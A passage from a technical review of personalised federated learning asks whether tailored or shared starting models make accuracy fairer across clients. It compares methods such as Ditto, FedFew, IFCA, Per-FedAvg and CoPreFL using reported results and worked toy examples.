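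Li and colleagues then proved that $\lambda^*$ also gives the smallest variance in test loss across clients, among all values of $\lambda$, so accuracy and fairness don't conflict within this family of models. At $\lambda^*$, the remaining errors follow the same distribution at every client, while any other value adds an error that differs from client to client.

The proof assumes that all clients have equally informative data and that their ideal parameters come from one bell-shaped distribution. This leaves out minority groups and data-poor clients, which are the usual reasons for worrying about fairness. Suppose instead that one client has four examples and another has 100, that the global model is exactly at the centre of the distribution, and that each client uses its own best $\lambda$. Under the global model, both clients have an expected error of 0.25. Their personal models lower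 this to $1/(1/\tau^2+n/\sigma^2)$, which is 0.125 for the first client and about 0.01 for the second. Both clients gain, but their expected errors are no longer equal, and the client with less data has the larger one.

The experiments on real data used clients of different sizes. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across clients in brackets. FEMNIST contains the handwritten characters described earlier, Fashion-MNIST small pictures of clothes, and CelebA photographs of celebrities.

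| Model | Fashion-MNIST | FEMNIST | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 91.1 (8) | 80.4 (11) | 91.1 (19) |
| Trained alone | 87.6 (10) | 62.8 (15) | 69.2 (27) |
| Global, then fine-tuned | – | 81.5 (9) | 91.2 (18) |
| Ditto | 94.3 (6) | 83.6 (10) | 91.4 (18) |

Ditto was more accurate than the global model on all three datasets, and its results were more even across clients. Li and colleagues also compared it with TERM, a method that trains one shared model and gives extra weight to clients with high losses. Averaged over their datasets, Ditto was about 5 points more accurate than TERM and had about 10% less variance.

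The fine-tuned model is the most informative comparison for judging tailored starts, because all clients began fine-tuning from the same global model. Their results were about as even as Ditto's. The one-point difference on FEMNIST means little, since Ditto's standard deviation is 9 points in another of the paper's comparisons on the same data. These results support the use of personal models to narrow gaps between clients, but they do not show that clients need different starting models.

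More recent work suggests that Ditto does little for a client with hardly any data. In *Perplexity Predicts Protection*, Naseer, Azhar and colleagues (2026) adapted pre-trained language models to three text-classification tasks with ten clients, the smallest of which typically had about 20 training examples. For the worst-served client, FedAvg was far better than training alone. Ditto achieved only 4 to 12% of that improvement, even with the best of three penalty strengths spanning a hundredfold range.

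The main score in that study favours shared models because it measures how each client's model performs on data from the whole federation. When Naseer and colleagues tested each model only on its own client's held-out data, Ditto's recovery ranged from −22% to +23% across the three tasks. This weak result is still consistent with the formula for $\lambda^*$, under which a client with 20 noisy examples should stay close to the global model.

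### Looser ties and local memory

In *Personalized Federated Learning towards Communication Efficiency, Robustness and Fairness*, Lin, Han and colleagues (2022) choose a random low-dimensional subspace before training and penalise a client's model only for differing from the global model within that subspace. The rest of the model is free to fit the client's own data. For linear regression with a single round of communication, they prove that the expected variance of test losses is never higher than Ditto's at the same $\lambda$. Their variance grows with the square of the subspace's dimension, whereas Ditto's grows with the square of the full model's dimension.

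If the subspace has no dimensions, the method becomes ordinary local training, so the result favours independence between clients. But losses can be even across clients without being low. In the CIFAR experiments, one version of the method had the highest accuracy, 79.2%, and tied for the lowest variance, equivalent to a standard deviation of about 10 points. On EMNIST, another set of handwritten characters, Ditto was slightly more accurate (90.9% against 90.7%) and equally even across clients. Lin and colleagues took each method's results from the round with its best test accuracy, which makes all the methods look better.

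A client can also personalise its predictions without having its own model parameters. In *Personalized Federated Learning through Local Memorization* (Marfoq, Neglia and colleagues, 2022), clients first train a global model with FedAvg. Each client then runs its own examples through the trained model and stores their internal features with the correct labels. To classify a new input, the client finds the ten stored examples with the most similar features and blends their labels with the global model's prediction. It uses its validation data to choose how much weight to give each.

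The method raised accuracy for poorly served clients on all six datasets. On FEMNIST, average accuracy rose from 83.4% to 88.2%, and accuracy at the bottom decile, the level that about a tenth of clients fall below, rose from 68.9% to 78.8%. This narrowed the gap between the two by about 5 points. The gap stayed the same on one split of CIFAR-100, where both figures rose by 7.6 points, and widened on Shakespeare, where the average rose by 3.3 points and the bottom decile by 2.3. Fine-tuning and Ditto each lowered both figures on Shakespeare.

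Every client in this method uses the same global parameters, so a tailored start cannot explain any of the improvement. The improvement is good evidence for the first half of the argument, that poorly served clients can gain a lot from personalisation, but it also shows that they can do so from a shared model.

### FedFew: a few server models for many clients

Guo and colleagues tested an approach closer to IFCA. Their method, FedFew, keeps a small number of server models, $K$, for a larger number of clients, $M$. It aims to minimise the loss of the worst-served client when every client uses whichever model suits it best:

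$$\min_{\theta_1,\dots,\theta_K}\;\max_i\;\min_k\;L_i(\theta_k)$$

Here $L_i(\theta_k)$ is the loss of server model $k$ on client $i$'s data. The maximum and minimum change abruptly when a different client or model takes the lead, which makes the objective hard to optimise, so Guo and colleagues replace both with smooth approximations. A round then works as follows:

1. The server sends all $K$ models to every client.
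2. Each client trains every model on its own data and returns $K$ gradients and $K$ losses.
3. The server gives more weight to clients that have high losses under all the models. For each client, it also gives more weight to the models that fit best. If two models' losses differ by the smoothing parameter $\mu$, the better one counts about 2.7 times as much.
4. The server updates each model with the weighted gradients.

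In FedFew, all clients start from the same set of models during training. After the last round, each client keeps the model with the lowest loss on its own data. Only this final choice is tailored to the client, and the chosen model would be a tailored start if the client then fine-tuned it.

The method emphasises badly served clients, but in the implementation, the server multiplies each client's loss by that client's share of all the data before computing the weights. A small client can therefore have a high loss and still be treated as well served.

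Guo and colleagues also proved a bound on how much worse clients do on average than with their ideal models. With $M$ clients and $K$ models, one term of the bound is proportional to $(M-K)/M$, so it shrinks as the server adds models. The other term grows with $\sqrt{K/n}$, where $n$ is the average number of examples per client, because more models need more data. With 20 clients, going from one model to three lowers $(M-K)/M$ only from 0.95 to 0.85. Because the bound is on the average across clients, it does not cover the gaps between them.

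The experiments used three server models and reported Jain's index for eight combinations of dataset and split. FedFew had the highest index, or tied for it, in all but one, which used one of the two medical datasets. Kvasir contains images of the digestive tract, which Guo and colleagues divided among five clients with a Dirichlet split. FedISIC contains images of skin lesions from six real medical centres.

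| Method | Kvasir: Jain's index | Kvasir: mean accuracy (SD) | Kvasir: worst client | FedISIC: Jain's index | FedISIC: mean accuracy (SD) | FedISIC: worst client |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.999 | 86.0 (2.3) | 82.2 | 0.945 | 64.7 (15.7) | 48.5 |
| Ditto | 0.994 | 92.4 (7.2) | 80.7 | 0.951 | 69.5 (15.7) | 52.2 |
| IFCA | 0.934 | 82.1 (21.9) | 40.2 | 0.873 | 53.6 (20.5) | 23.2 |
| FedFew | 0.996 | 92.8 (6.1) | 83.9 | 0.958 | 69.6 (14.6) | 55.4 |

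IFCA's results go against the view that tailored models narrow the gaps between clients. It was less even than FedAvg on both medical datasets, and its worst client scored 42 points lower than FedAvg's on Kvasir and 25 points lower on FedISIC. Scarce data cannot fully explain the Kvasir result, since the worst client there reached 80.5% when clients trained alone. With only five clients and three cluster models, one client may have been left with a model that suited it badly. On the other six combinations, IFCA was more even than FedAvg in four and less even in two.

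FedAvg had a near-perfect index on Kvasir, with all its clients scoring between 82% and 89%. FedFew's clients scored between 84% and almost 100%, so the gaps between them were larger, but its worst client did slightly better than FedAvg's.

Small changes in Jain's index can again correspond to much larger changes in spread. On FedISIC, the index rises from 0.945 to 0.958 when the standard deviation falls from 24% of the mean to 21%. On Kvasir, the variance under IFCA is about 90 times that under FedAvg, but the index drops only from 0.999 under FedAvg to 0.934 under IFCA. *Convergence-Privacy-Fairness Trade-Off in Personalized Federated Learning* (2025) uses variance instead of the index because variance is more sensitive to outliers.

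Part of FedFew's lead comes from its higher average accuracy, which raises the index even if the spread stays the same. In four of the eight combinations, the standard deviation across clients was larger under FedFew than under FedAvg. On CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, it was 9.1 points under FedFew and 8.6 under FedAvg, but the index still rose from 0.981 with FedAvg to 0.990 with FedFew because average accuracy rose from 61% to 88%.

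Varying the number of server models, $K$, comes closer to isolating the effect of tailoring. With $K=1$, every client receives the same model, so the method only gives extra weight to badly served clients. On Kvasir, the worst client scored 79.5% with one model, 83.9% with three and 81.2% with five. On AG News, a set of news articles, the worst client's accuracy showed no clear trend as the number of models rose from one to five (84.5%, 73.8%, 83.9%, 78.0% and 86.3%).

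On CIFAR-10, a single model ($K=1$) had the highest average accuracy, 91.3%, compared with 61.2% for FedAvg. Guo and colleagues suggest that one well-trained model can serve all clients there because their images come from one underlying collection. That does not explain why FedAvg, which also trains a single model, did so much worse. The scores may include some local training, in which case the $K=1$ result is for a shared start that clients then fine-tuned.

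### Soft and hard assignment

IFCA assigns each client to one cluster, which is called hard assignment. Soft assignment lets a client draw on or contribute to several models. This should be safer for a client between clusters, because a small change in its data cannot switch it to a completely different model. Guo and colleagues credit soft selection for FedFew's advantage over IFCA.

FedFew's own tests make it doubtful that soft assignment explains the difference in fairness between it and IFCA. When $\mu$ is very small, FedFew puts 99.7% of a client's weight on one model, which is practically hard assignment. When $\mu$ is 1, the three models get almost equal weight. Fairness was similar at both extremes, with a standard deviation across clients of 9.1 to 9.4 points, compared with 10.2 at an intermediate value of 0.1. FedFew also weights badly served clients differently from IFCA and has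 every client train every model, and either of these could explain the difference.

Dehghanpour, Noori and colleagues (2026), in *From Classifier Heads to Encoder Prototypes*, isolated the effect of soft assignment more cleanly. They split a network into an encoder, which turns an image into features, and a head, which turns features into a label. Each client keeps a private head. The server groups clients with similar heads, averages the encoders within each group and softly assigns each client a mixture of the group averages. On CIFAR-100 with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.3, replacing the mixture with the single closest group average lowered mean accuracy by 0.85 points. It lowered accuracy by about 1 point for both the worst client and the worst fifth of clients. Soft assignment therefore helped the worst-served clients only slightly more than the average client.

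Another of their tests used images rotated differently for different clients, and compared one average encoder for all clients with four group averages. The group averages raised mean accuracy by 0.7 points and the worst client's accuracy by 0.5 points, but the worst client's accuracy varied by more than 0.5 points between repeated runs. The mixed encoders are used only after training and never fed back into it, so these results concern personalised final models, not personalised starts.

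The same study is one of the few to measure client fairness for FedALA, which does tailor the starting model. Dehghanpour and colleagues compared 10 methods in 11 settings with 20 clients each. The baseline in the table trains one shared encoder and gives each client a private head, so it is already partly personalised. FedSoft is a clustering method with soft assignment, and HDC-FL is their own method.

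| Method | Mean accuracy (%) | Worst client (%) | Worst fifth of clients (%) | Gap between best and worst (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared encoder, private heads | 83.4 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 11.2 |
| FedALA | 84.2 | 77.7 | 79.8 | 11.1 |
| IFCA | 83.6 | 71.3 | 77.6 | 17.9 |
| FedSoft | 84.2 | 76.5 | 79.3 | 12.4 |
| HDC-FL | 88.1 | 82.1 | 84.4 | 9.7 |

FedALA raised accuracy by 0.7 to 0.8 points for the average client, the worst client and the worst fifth, and left the gap between best and worst almost unchanged. The gains are small, and the tailored start may not explain them, because FedALA also does not use private heads the way the baseline does. If the tailored start was responsible, it helped the worst clients about as much as the others.

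## The case that tailored starts leave some clients worse off

A model fitted to one client's data also fits the noise in those data. The fewer examples a client has, the further noise can push its estimate from the truth, so moving towards that estimate can leave the client worse off if the global model already served it well. A start built from similar clients has the same weakness when there are few of them. In the toy model with ten clients, cluster starts nearly doubled the minority's error when each client had one noisy sample.

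Suppose the global model lies at a distance $d$ from a client's best value. The client moves a fraction $s$ of the way towards the average of its own $n$ samples, whose noise has variance $\sigma^2$. Its expected squared error changes from $d^2$ to $(1-s)^2d^2+s^2\sigma^2/n$, so personalisation harms it if

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}>\frac{2-s}{s}\,d^2$$

Clients with little or noisy data can meet this condition, and so can clients that the global model already fits. Smaller steps make harm less likely because the right-hand side grows without limit as $s$ approaches zero.

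Suppose the best value is 0 for nine clients and 1 for a tenth, the global model is at their average, 0.1, and $\sigma^2/n$ is 0.05 for everyone. Average error is lowest when each client moves 64% of the way from the global model to its local estimate. This cuts the average error from 0.09 to 0.032 and the gap between the tenth client and the others from 0.80 to 0.10, but it more than doubles the error of the other nine, from 0.01 to 0.022. To avoid harming anyone, clients could move at most a third of the way, which would leave the average error at 0.046. The average error and the gap between clients can therefore both fall while most clients end up worse off.

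### Counting harmed clients

In 2022, Wu and colleagues counted the clients harmed by fine-tuning on seven datasets. For the first four datasets in the table, the test clients had not taken part in federated training. The School and ADNI results are mean squared errors, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Task | Examples per client (mean) | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Harmed clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
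| EMNIST | Handwritten characters | 198 | 84.4% | 90.3% | 5.2% |
| StackOverflow | Next word | 397 | 26.9% | 28.2% | 14% |
| Landmarks | Photographs of landmarks | 130 | 56.4% | 77.3% | 5.6% |
| TedMulti | Next word, English and Spanish | 113 | 16.0% | 16.2% | 40% |
| Vehicle | Sensor readings | 1,900 | 88.6% | 93.9% | 4.4% |
| School | School records | 111 | 0.0130 | 0.0116 | 33% |
| ADNI | Brain images | 5,405 | 0.0141 | 0.0124 | 0% |

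Fine-tuning improved the average on every dataset, but on all except one, some clients did worse. On EMNIST and Landmarks, it also reduced the standard deviation across clients, from 10 points to 6 and from 16 to 11, although about one client in twenty did worse.

Within StackOverflow, the clients that lost accuracy tended to have few examples for fine-tuning. The amount of data explains less of the difference between datasets. Landmarks clients have a third as many examples as StackOverflow clients on average, but a much smaller share of them lost accuracy, probably because fine-tuning raised average accuracy on Landmarks by 21 points.

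Some of the apparent harm is measurement noise. If fine-tuning only changed a few answers at random, nearly half of the clients would appear to do worse. TedMulti's 40% is close to that, and its average gain was only 0.2 points. Wu and colleagues found that smaller evaluation sets made clients' gains and losses look larger, even with the same model and the same clients.

In the paper, the fine-tuning settings were chosen for average accuracy, but a different learning rate harmed the fewest clients. The paper is inconsistent about whether that rate is higher or lower. In one example, a rate of 0.1 gives the higher average and 0.25 harms fewer clients, but the general description is that a moderately large rate gives the best average and a small one harms the fewest clients. The toy calculation supports the general description. When all clients share one setting, a large step can give the best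 average because a few distant clients gain more than the many others lose.

One possible remedy is to let each client choose its own settings. This did worse than a common setting on StackOverflow but better on ADNI, where clients have thousands of images.

All of these clients fine-tuned from a shared start, so the counts concern personalisation in general. The benchmark also includes the local-memory method of Marfoq and colleagues, which does not change the global parameters. It harmed 19.8% of EMNIST clients, almost four times as many as fine-tuning, and 37.8% of ADNI clients, where fine-tuning harmed none. Relying on local examples can evidently harm clients even when the starting model is unchanged.

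The benchmark's closest evidence on tailored starts comes from HypCluster, which works in the same way as IFCA. Wu and colleagues did not count how many clients it harmed, but they did cut the data each client had for personalisation to a half and then a quarter. The accuracy of fine-tuning and local memory fell quickly, while HypCluster's held up. A HypCluster client only has to pick the best of several finished models, which takes less data than training one. On Landmarks, however, HypCluster improved on the global model by only 0.9 points, and 92% of clients ended up in the same cluster.

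### Higher training accuracy, lower test accuracy

*Federated Learning with Partial Model Personalization* (Pillutla, Malik and colleagues, 2022) compared training and test results client by client. Its StackOverflow experiment used 1,000 users, each with at least 100 training sequences. Every method started from the same FedAvg model, and clients then personalised all or part of the network.

Training accuracy rose on every device, but test accuracy fell on some, which is the usual sign of overfitting. Most of the devices that lost test accuracy had relatively few training samples, but so did many of those that gained the most. Scarce data made the outcome more variable. Barring clients with little data from personalising would have protected some of them but denied others large gains.

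Pillutla and colleagues tried two standard remedies. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, worked best at a rate of 0.3. At that rate, it cut the number of harmed devices from 256 to 193 out of 1,000 and raised average accuracy by 0.18 points, but higher rates made results worse. The second, a penalty on changes to the parameters, left the distribution of gains and losses almost unchanged at the strength that gave the best average accuracy. A stronger penalty brought devices' results closer together but lowered the average.

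Over five runs with different random seeds, personalisation helped some devices in some runs and hurt them in others. For those devices, the harm is partly due to chance and is not a fixed disadvantage, but it still leaves the user with a worse model.

Overfitting can also erase knowledge that a client will need later. In the landmark data that Pillutla and colleagues used, almost 23% of a device's test images showed landmarks absent from its training images. Fine-tuning the whole network gave an average accuracy of 62.9%, while training small personal modules inside a shared network gave 66.4%. They attribute the difference partly to less forgetting.

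*FedAvg for HAR* (2026) reports the same trade-off in human activity recognition. Personal models scored above 80% on their own clients' data but only 55% to 70% on a global test set, where the shared model scored 81%. A client whose habits change could therefore lose from personalisation even if it gains on current data. Stopping fine-tuning early limits this risk, because in the experiments of Wu and colleagues, more passes raised accuracy on a client's own data and lowered it on data drawn from all test clients.

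*A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) proposes that each client first train only the last layer and then the whole network. On most datasets, this gave the highest accuracy on other clients' data among the methods compared. The result is evidence of less forgetting, but it doesn't show how many clients lost accuracy on their own data.

### When the bottom falls

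Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) compared more than 20 variants of personalised methods in *pFL-Bench*. Their "bottom accuracy" is the bottom decile across clients, which leaves out the noisiest results from very small clients. They also fine-tuned the HypCluster models, so their results, unlike those of most studies, can be used to compare fine-tuning from a shared start with fine-tuning from a cluster start.

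The table gives mean accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across clients in brackets. SST-2 is a set of film-review sentences labelled by sentiment, and PubMed is a network of scientific papers linked by citations.

| Model | FEMNIST: mean (SD) | FEMNIST: bottom | SST-2: mean (SD) | SST-2: bottom | PubMed: mean (SD) | PubMed: bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 82.4 (9.9) | 69.1 | 76.3 (22.0) | 44.9 | 86.7 (3.9) | 79.8 |
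| FedAvg, fine-tuned | 85.2 (8.7) | 72.3 | 75.4 (27.7) | 31.1 | 86.7 (3.9) | 80.6 |
| HypCluster | 82.3 (9.7) | 68.6 | 57.3 (39.3) | 0.0 | 86.8 (5.1) | 77.7 |
| HypCluster, fine-tuned | 86.6 (7.8) | 75.7 | 56.5 (42.6) | 0.0 | 86.0 (5.7) | 76.5 |

Compared with FedAvg, fine-tuning from the shared start raised the bottom client score by 3 points on FEMNIST but lowered it by 14 points on SST-2, where the mean fell by only 1. That drop in the bottom score means some clients did worse than under FedAvg.

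The cluster start made both outcomes more extreme. After fine-tuning, its bottom accuracy was 3 points higher than the shared start's on FEMNIST, but 4 points lower on PubMed and far lower on SST-2, where it fell to zero. IFCA's low scores on medical images, described earlier, are consistent with these losses. As with IFCA, the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the start, and Chen and colleagues tuned each method separately.

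The SST-2 figures need some caution because each client has few test sentences. The average client has 1,364 sentences, but the appendices to *pFL-Bench* give a split of about 60:15:1 between training, validation and test data, which leaves roughly 18 for testing. A client can score zero when its few test sentences share one label and the model always predicts the other. On PubMed, the bottom figure comes from one of only five clients. On a set of tweets with a median of seven per account, bottom accuracy was zero both before and after fine-tuning, while mean accuracy rose from 57.0% to 68.5%. With so few test tweets per account, bottom accuracy cannot show whether the worst-served users gained.

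In *New Metrics to Evaluate the Performance and Fairness of Personalized Federated Learning*, Divi, Lin and colleagues (2021) compared each client's personal model with the better of the global model and a model the client trained alone. They warned that averages could mislead, and gave an invented example in which the method with the highest average accuracy improved on FedAvg for only two of nine users.

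Their experiments on real data were more reassuring. They tested four methods on three ways of splitting CIFAR-10 among ten clients, and none of the methods left any client worse off. These clients averaged about 3,600 training images each, so the result fits the view that harm occurs mainly when clients have little data.

The most accurate method was not always the fairest. On a Dirichlet split, PersFL had the highest average accuracy, 59.6% against 59.2% for pFedMe, but pFedMe's improvements were more even across clients. The comparison used ten clients and the accuracy gap was only 0.4 points, so it shows little more than that the two rankings can differ.

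### Hospitals that would do better alone

In *Graph-Based Dynamic Expert Selection for Personalized Federated Learning*, Mueller and Street (2026) counted clients with negative relative accuracy, meaning those that did worse with a federated method than with a model trained only on their own data. They ignored losses of up to half a point to allow for noise. Some of the clients they counted may still have done better than they would have with a global model.

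In one test, Mueller and Street predicted deaths in intensive care at 50 US hospitals. When each hospital trained alone, the mean balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for patients who died and patients who survived) was 66.2%. FedGH, a method that trains a shared prediction layer, raised the mean to 66.7% but left 51% of the hospitals worse off. Another method, FML, raised it to 68.1% and left 32% worse off. Mueller and Street conclude that a baseline's average gain is a poor guide to how many clients benefit.

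The half-point margin is small for such data. The smallest hospitals had about 300 stays, of which 15% went into the test set. If a test set contains ten deaths, changing the prediction for one of those patients moves balanced accuracy by 5 points. The study averaged its counts over three runs, which reduces the noise but does not remove it.

Their own method, FedDES, starts from no common model. Each client trains a model independently and shares it, then learns which of the clients' models to rely on for each new input. It can always fall back on its own. FedDES raised the mean to 73.1% and left 15% of hospitals worse off, the lowest share of any method tested. The share was 3% on two of the three CIFAR-10 splits and zero on the third. Keeping an unpersonalised fallback seems to prevent much of the harm, but FedDES differs from the other methods in too many ways to attribute the lower share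 to this alone.

For a client with almost no data, the useful alternative to a tailored start is the shared model. Naseer and colleagues tested three methods that keep every client on the shared model, including FedAvg. All three did far better than Ditto, which did little for the worst-served client, but the score they used favours shared models.

The measurements also suggest why staying on the shared model helps. The majority's updates and the smallest client's updates pointed in nearly unrelated directions, with an average cosine of 0.013 (−1 would mean direct opposition), so the majority's updates were not cancelling out the smallest client's. The smallest client benefited from the average even though it had little influence on it.

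*Local Performance vs. Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) counts the clients whose accuracy stays below a chosen level after local fine-tuning. It finds that a considerable number benefit less from the federation. But a client can fall below a fixed level because its task is hard, so the count doesn't show how many clients were harmed. None of these recent studies counts the clients that do worse with a tailored start than with a shared one.

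### Can a client decide to keep the global model?

The simplest protection is to make personalisation optional. Wu and colleagues suggest that a client could accept a fine-tuned model only if it beats the global model by some margin on held-out data, and they cite a speech-recognition system that already used acceptance criteria. Such a rule would prevent most of the harm described above if clients had enough held-out data, but the clients most at risk have the least.

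Suppose a client compares its fine-tuned model with the global model on held-out examples and keeps the global one in a tie. On 15% of the client's inputs, exactly one of the two models is right. If fine-tuning is harmful, the fine-tuned model alone is right on 5% of inputs and the global model alone on 10%, so fine-tuning lowers accuracy by 5 percentage points. If fine-tuning is helpful, the two figures are reversed.

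| Held-out examples | Client accepts the fine-tuned model if it gets | Accepts a harmful model | Rejects a helpful model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | At least one more right | 18% | 39% |
| 20 | At least two more right | 7% | 63% |
| 200 | At least one more right | 3% | 4% |

With 200 examples, the client almost always chooses correctly. With 20, it accepts a harmful model almost one time in five, and a stricter margin that prevents this also makes it reject most helpful models. The client also can't fine-tune on the examples it holds out for the test, so a client that sets aside 20 of its 40 examples ends up with a worse personal model. Choosing among several candidates, such as different learning rates or cluster models, makes it more likely that a poor one will look best.

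The server could instead use many validation clients to find the dataset size above which fine-tuning usually helps, and apply that threshold to every client. A small client would then not have to judge from 20 examples whether fine-tuning helps, but the threshold would also exclude the small devices that gained most in the experiments of Pillutla and colleagues.

Pillutla and colleagues themselves recommend testing both models after deployment and keeping the one that works better. A phone keyboard can do this easily, because it can compare each prediction with the word the user types. A small clinic may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was correct, and in the meantime some of its patients would depend on the worse model.

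## The case for one shared start designed to be fair

To benefit from a tailored start, a client needs either enough data to pick the right cluster or an earlier local model worth keeping. Clients with little data often have neither. A shared start requires neither, and new clients can use it immediately. It also draws on every client's data and avoids the risk of averaging models that started from different weights. On this view, the problem with FedAvg is the objective used to train the shared model, and a model trained to adapt well or to serve clients evenly would make tailored starts unnecessary.

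In the earlier one-parameter example, the best value is 0 for three clients and 1 for the fourth. If each client starts from FedAvg's 0.1 and moves halfway to its best value, the three end with an error of 0.0025 and the fourth with about 0.20. From a shared start of 0.5, all four end with 0.0625. This removes the gap without tailoring the start to each client, but the three majority clients have 25 times the error they had before, and the average over clients rises from 0.053 to 0.063. These increases are larger when the clients' best values are further apart.

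### Per-FedAvg: a start trained to adapt

Fallah, Mokhtari and Ozdaglar (2020), in *Personalized Federated Learning*, built on model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which trains a model so that it can learn a new task in a few steps. FedAvg looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss as they stand. Per-FedAvg looks for those with the lowest average loss after each client has taken one gradient step on its own data:

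$$\text{FedAvg: }\min_w\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f_i(w)\qquad\text{Per-FedAvg: }\min_w\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f_i\big(w-\alpha\nabla f_i(w)\big)$$

Here $f_i$ is client $i$'s loss, $n$ is the number of clients and $\alpha$ is the step size. Unlike standard FedAvg, both formulas give every client the same weight.

A round of Per-FedAvg differs from one of FedAvg only in the local training. For each update, the client takes a trial gradient step on one batch of data, then uses a second batch to compute the gradient at the point it reaches. It multiplies this gradient by $I-\alpha\nabla^2 f_i(w)$, which accounts for how the trial step depends on $w$, and applies the result to the parameters it had before the trial. The server averages the clients' models as usual. After training, every client receives the same $w$ and adapts it with a gradient step on its own data.

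A quadratic example shows when Per-FedAvg's objective changes the start. Suppose client $i$'s loss is $\frac{h_i}{2}(w-c_i)^2$, where $c_i$ is its best value and $h_i$ is the curvature of the loss. One gradient step of size $\alpha$ leaves a fraction $1-\alpha h_i$ of the distance to $c_i$. FedAvg's objective therefore gives client $i$'s squared distance a weight of $h_i$, and Per-FedAvg's gives it $h_i(1-\alpha h_i)^2$. If all clients have the same curvature, both objectives give the same start. If curvatures differ, Per-FedAvg gives more relative weight than FedAvg to clients that adapt slowly, because one step removes less of their distance to $c_i$.

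With a fast client ($c=0$, $h=1$), a slow client ($c=1$, $h=0.2$) and $\alpha=0.5$, Per-FedAvg moves the start from 0.17 to 0.39, which narrows the gap between the clients' losses after one step from 0.053 to 0.011. If two more slow clients with $c=1$ are added, Per-FedAvg moves the start from 0.38 to 0.66 and widens the gap from 0.014 to 0.045, because the fast client is now the outlier. The objective is still an average over clients, so it helps a badly served client only if that client also adapts slowly.

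Fallah and colleagues tested Per-FedAvg with 50 clients. Half of them held equal numbers of images from five classes. Each of the others held images from two classes, mostly from one that the first half did not have. Computing the second derivatives takes a lot of computation, so the experiments used two approximations. The first-order version leaves out the correction factor, and the Hessian-free version estimates it from differences between gradients. The figures are average accuracies after every client took one step from its method's shared start.

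| Dataset | Local steps per round | $\alpha$ | FedAvg (%) | Per-FedAvg, first-order (%) | Per-FedAvg, Hessian-free (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 10 | 0.01 | 76.0 | 78.0 | 79.9 |
| MNIST digits | 4 | 0.01 | 60.2 | 64.6 | 70.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.001 | 40.5 | 47.0 | 50.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 0.001 | 38.4 | 34.0 | 43.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 0.01 | 36.0 | 25.3 | 46.3 |

The Hessian-free version beat FedAvg by 4 to 11 points, while the version that needs less computation did worse than FedAvg in two of the five settings. All three methods got the same single fine-tuning step, so the comparison isolates the starting model. But Fallah and colleagues report only the average over clients, so a gain of 10 points could have gone entirely to half of them. They also describe the final step as using the test data, which would inflate every result in the table.

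FedAvg is more similar to Per-FedAvg than it looks from the two formulas. *Improving Federated Learning Personalization via Model Agnostic Meta Learning* (2019) shows experimentally that FedAvg already behaves as a meta-learning algorithm. A FedAvg client computes its second gradient after it has moved towards its own data, and first-order Per-FedAvg uses this same gradient. FedAvg with several local steps therefore favours parameters that adapt well. The paper also aims for an initial model that is good before any adaptation, which matters for fairness because some clients have little or no data to adapt with.

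### CoPreFL: a start trained for even results

Per-FedAvg prepares a start for individual clients to adapt, whereas CoPreFL, proposed by Chu, Han and colleagues (2024) in *Rethinking the Starting Point*, prepares one for a whole new federation. The federation's clients train one global model together from this start, and that model is meant to be both accurate overall and similarly accurate for each client. AAAI published the final paper in April 2025.

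Pre-training takes place on a separate set of clients. Each of them splits its data at random into a support set (80%) for training and a query set (20%) that stands in for unseen data. A round then runs as follows:

1. The server picks $m$ clients and sends them the current model.
2. Each client trains the model on its support set and returns it.
3. The server averages the returned models, weighted by the size of the support sets. The result is a temporary global model.
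4. Each client downloads the temporary model and, without training it, computes its loss $L_j$ and the gradient of that loss on its query set. It sends both to the server.
5. The server combines the losses into one meta-loss and moves the temporary model one gradient step in the direction that lowers it. The result is the model for the next round.

The meta-loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{meta}}=\gamma\sum_{j=1}^m L_j+(1-\gamma)\,\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\left(L_j-\bar L\right)^2$$

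where $\bar L$ is the mean query loss. The first term is the total loss and the second is the variance of the losses across clients. With $\gamma=1$ the server cares only about the total, and with $\gamma=0$ only about evenness.

Differentiating the meta-loss shows how much each client counts in the last step. The server multiplies client $j$'s gradient by

$$\gamma+(1-\gamma)\frac{2}{m}\left(L_j-\bar L\right)$$

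Clients with above-average losses get extra weight, but usually not much, because the formula sums the losses but averages the squared deviations. With 20 clients, a client whose loss is one unit above the mean counts 3% more than a client at the mean when $\gamma=0.75$, and 30% more when $\gamma=0.25$. At $\gamma=0$, clients with below-average losses get negative weights, so the server's step makes the model worse for them. The model remains accurate despite this because the support-set training in every round still lowers the losses.

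### What the start changed

Chu and colleagues pre-trained on 80 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and kept the other 20 for new tasks. Each of the ten tasks used five of those 20 classes, divided among ten new clients by a Dirichlet split with parameter 0.5. The new clients ran plain FedAvg for 50 rounds, and Chu and colleagues tested the final global model on each client's own test images. They did the same with Tiny-ImageNet, using 160 classes for pre-training and another 40 for the new tasks. Central pre-training is ordinary training on pooled data on one computer. Variances are in squared percentage points, averaged over the ten tasks.

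| Starting model | CIFAR-100: accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100: variance | Tiny-ImageNet: accuracy (%) | Tiny-ImageNet: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 75.32 | 41.39 | 75.50 | 54.88 |
| Central pre-training | 81.30 | 69.44 | 83.19 | 42.69 |
| Per-FedAvg | 81.58 | 49.73 | 82.93 | 38.93 |
| CoPreFL | 83.29 | 34.69 | 85.23 | 35.40 |

The rows differ only in the starting model, so they offer some of the cleanest evidence that the starting model can affect fairness between clients, and that the effect can remain after 50 rounds of training. Training was fairly light, with five local steps per round and a small learning rate, so the randomly initialized model had little time to catch up.

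On CIFAR-100, central pre-training raised average accuracy by 6 points but also made accuracy less equal, with the standard deviation across clients rising from 6.4 to 8.3 points. The worst-served clients probably still gained, though less than the better-served ones. If accuracies are roughly bell-shaped, the lowest of ten clients would be about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, or near 65% with the random start and near 69% with the pre-trained one.

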